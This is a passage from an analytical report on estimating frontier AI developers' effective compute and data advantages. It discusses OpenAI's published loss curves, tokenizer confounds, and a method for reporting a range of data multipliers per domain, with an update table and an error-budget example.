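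The bend may have a simpler cause than a burst of new discoveries. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the bend as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the fast pace would end once OpenAI had used up the backlog.

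Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the chart may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that the sample of test text is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The test text is OpenAI's own code, so a larger share of code in the training mix could lower the loss without making the model better at much else. Publishing the loss on several kinds of text would help analysts spot this.

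Loss curves are most useful alongside capability scores, because together they show which stage of training produced a gain. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Nearly all of those 22 points must come from later training and the extra reasoning it made possible. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Any data advantage OpenAI gained in those years was therefore probably in its tasks, graders and user feedback, with little from better pre-training text.

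Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that loss does not depend on RL, so the curves miss the gains from training environments. We also can't compare the levels of the two companies' curves, because their tokenizers and test texts differ. The companies could make the levels largely comparable by testing their models on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

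Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's published figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Publishing an ablation of a company's private data would presumably help its competitors more, because it would show them exactly what to copy.

### Reporting a range for each domain

No single method isolates the effect of data, so an analyst should report a range of multipliers for each domain and state the date and what data rivals could use at the time. In an invented coding example, an experiment on an open model gives a multiplier of 1.3 to 2.5, with a middle value of 1.8. The leading developer trains at a much larger scale, where the effect might be half or twice as large, so the range becomes 0.65 to 5. A developer can leave out data that doesn't help, so the analyst raises the lower end to 1.

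The analyst should next compare this range with the residual, which was 3.2 with a range of 1 to 10 in the first example. The two are compatible. If the residual had been between 1 and 2, a data multiplier of 5 would be possible only if the developer's other methods were much worse than its rivals'. The analyst should look for signs of this, such as failed training runs, before lowering the upper end. The analyst can then check the range against the spending ratio and any event study. The spending ratio measures only the value of a little more data, so it can't set the upper end, but a developer that spends heavily on new tasks evidently expects them to be useful.

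Analysts can then use the multiplier range of 1 to 5 to calculate effective share. If its rivals had multipliers of 1, a developer with 30% of the industry's compute would have between 30% and 68% of the effective compute in coding. Reporting only the middle value, 44%, would hide most of this uncertainty. Where rivals have no comparable data, as with records of police surveillance, analysts should report success rates on the task instead.

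New evidence should change the range in these ways:

| Observation | Effect on the range |
|---|---|
| The developer or an inside evaluator publishes an ablation at full scale | Narrow it sharply, and drop the allowance for scale |
| The lead holds up on new tests that nobody could have trained on | Raise the lower end |
| A rival buys similar tasks and closes the gap without much more compute | Lower the upper end for current models, and record how long the rival took |
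| Test questions leak into training data, as happened with CursorBench | Widen it, or discard that test |
| Rivals accuse the developer of distillation | Widen it downwards, since other models' answers may explain the lead |
| The developer hires a rival's research team at the same time as it gets new data | Widen it downwards |
| The test is close to its maximum score | Widen it upwards, because small gains in score may hide large ones in compute |

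Some disclosures improve the estimate more than others. Suppose error in the score could make the multiplier too high or too low by a factor of 3.2, and error in the compute estimate could do so by a factor of 2. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 3.8. Learning the exact compute would reduce this only to 3.2. Testing the model on four times as many independent questions would halve the score error on a logarithmic scale and reduce the total to about 2.5, without any help from the developer. Doing both would reduce it to 1.8.
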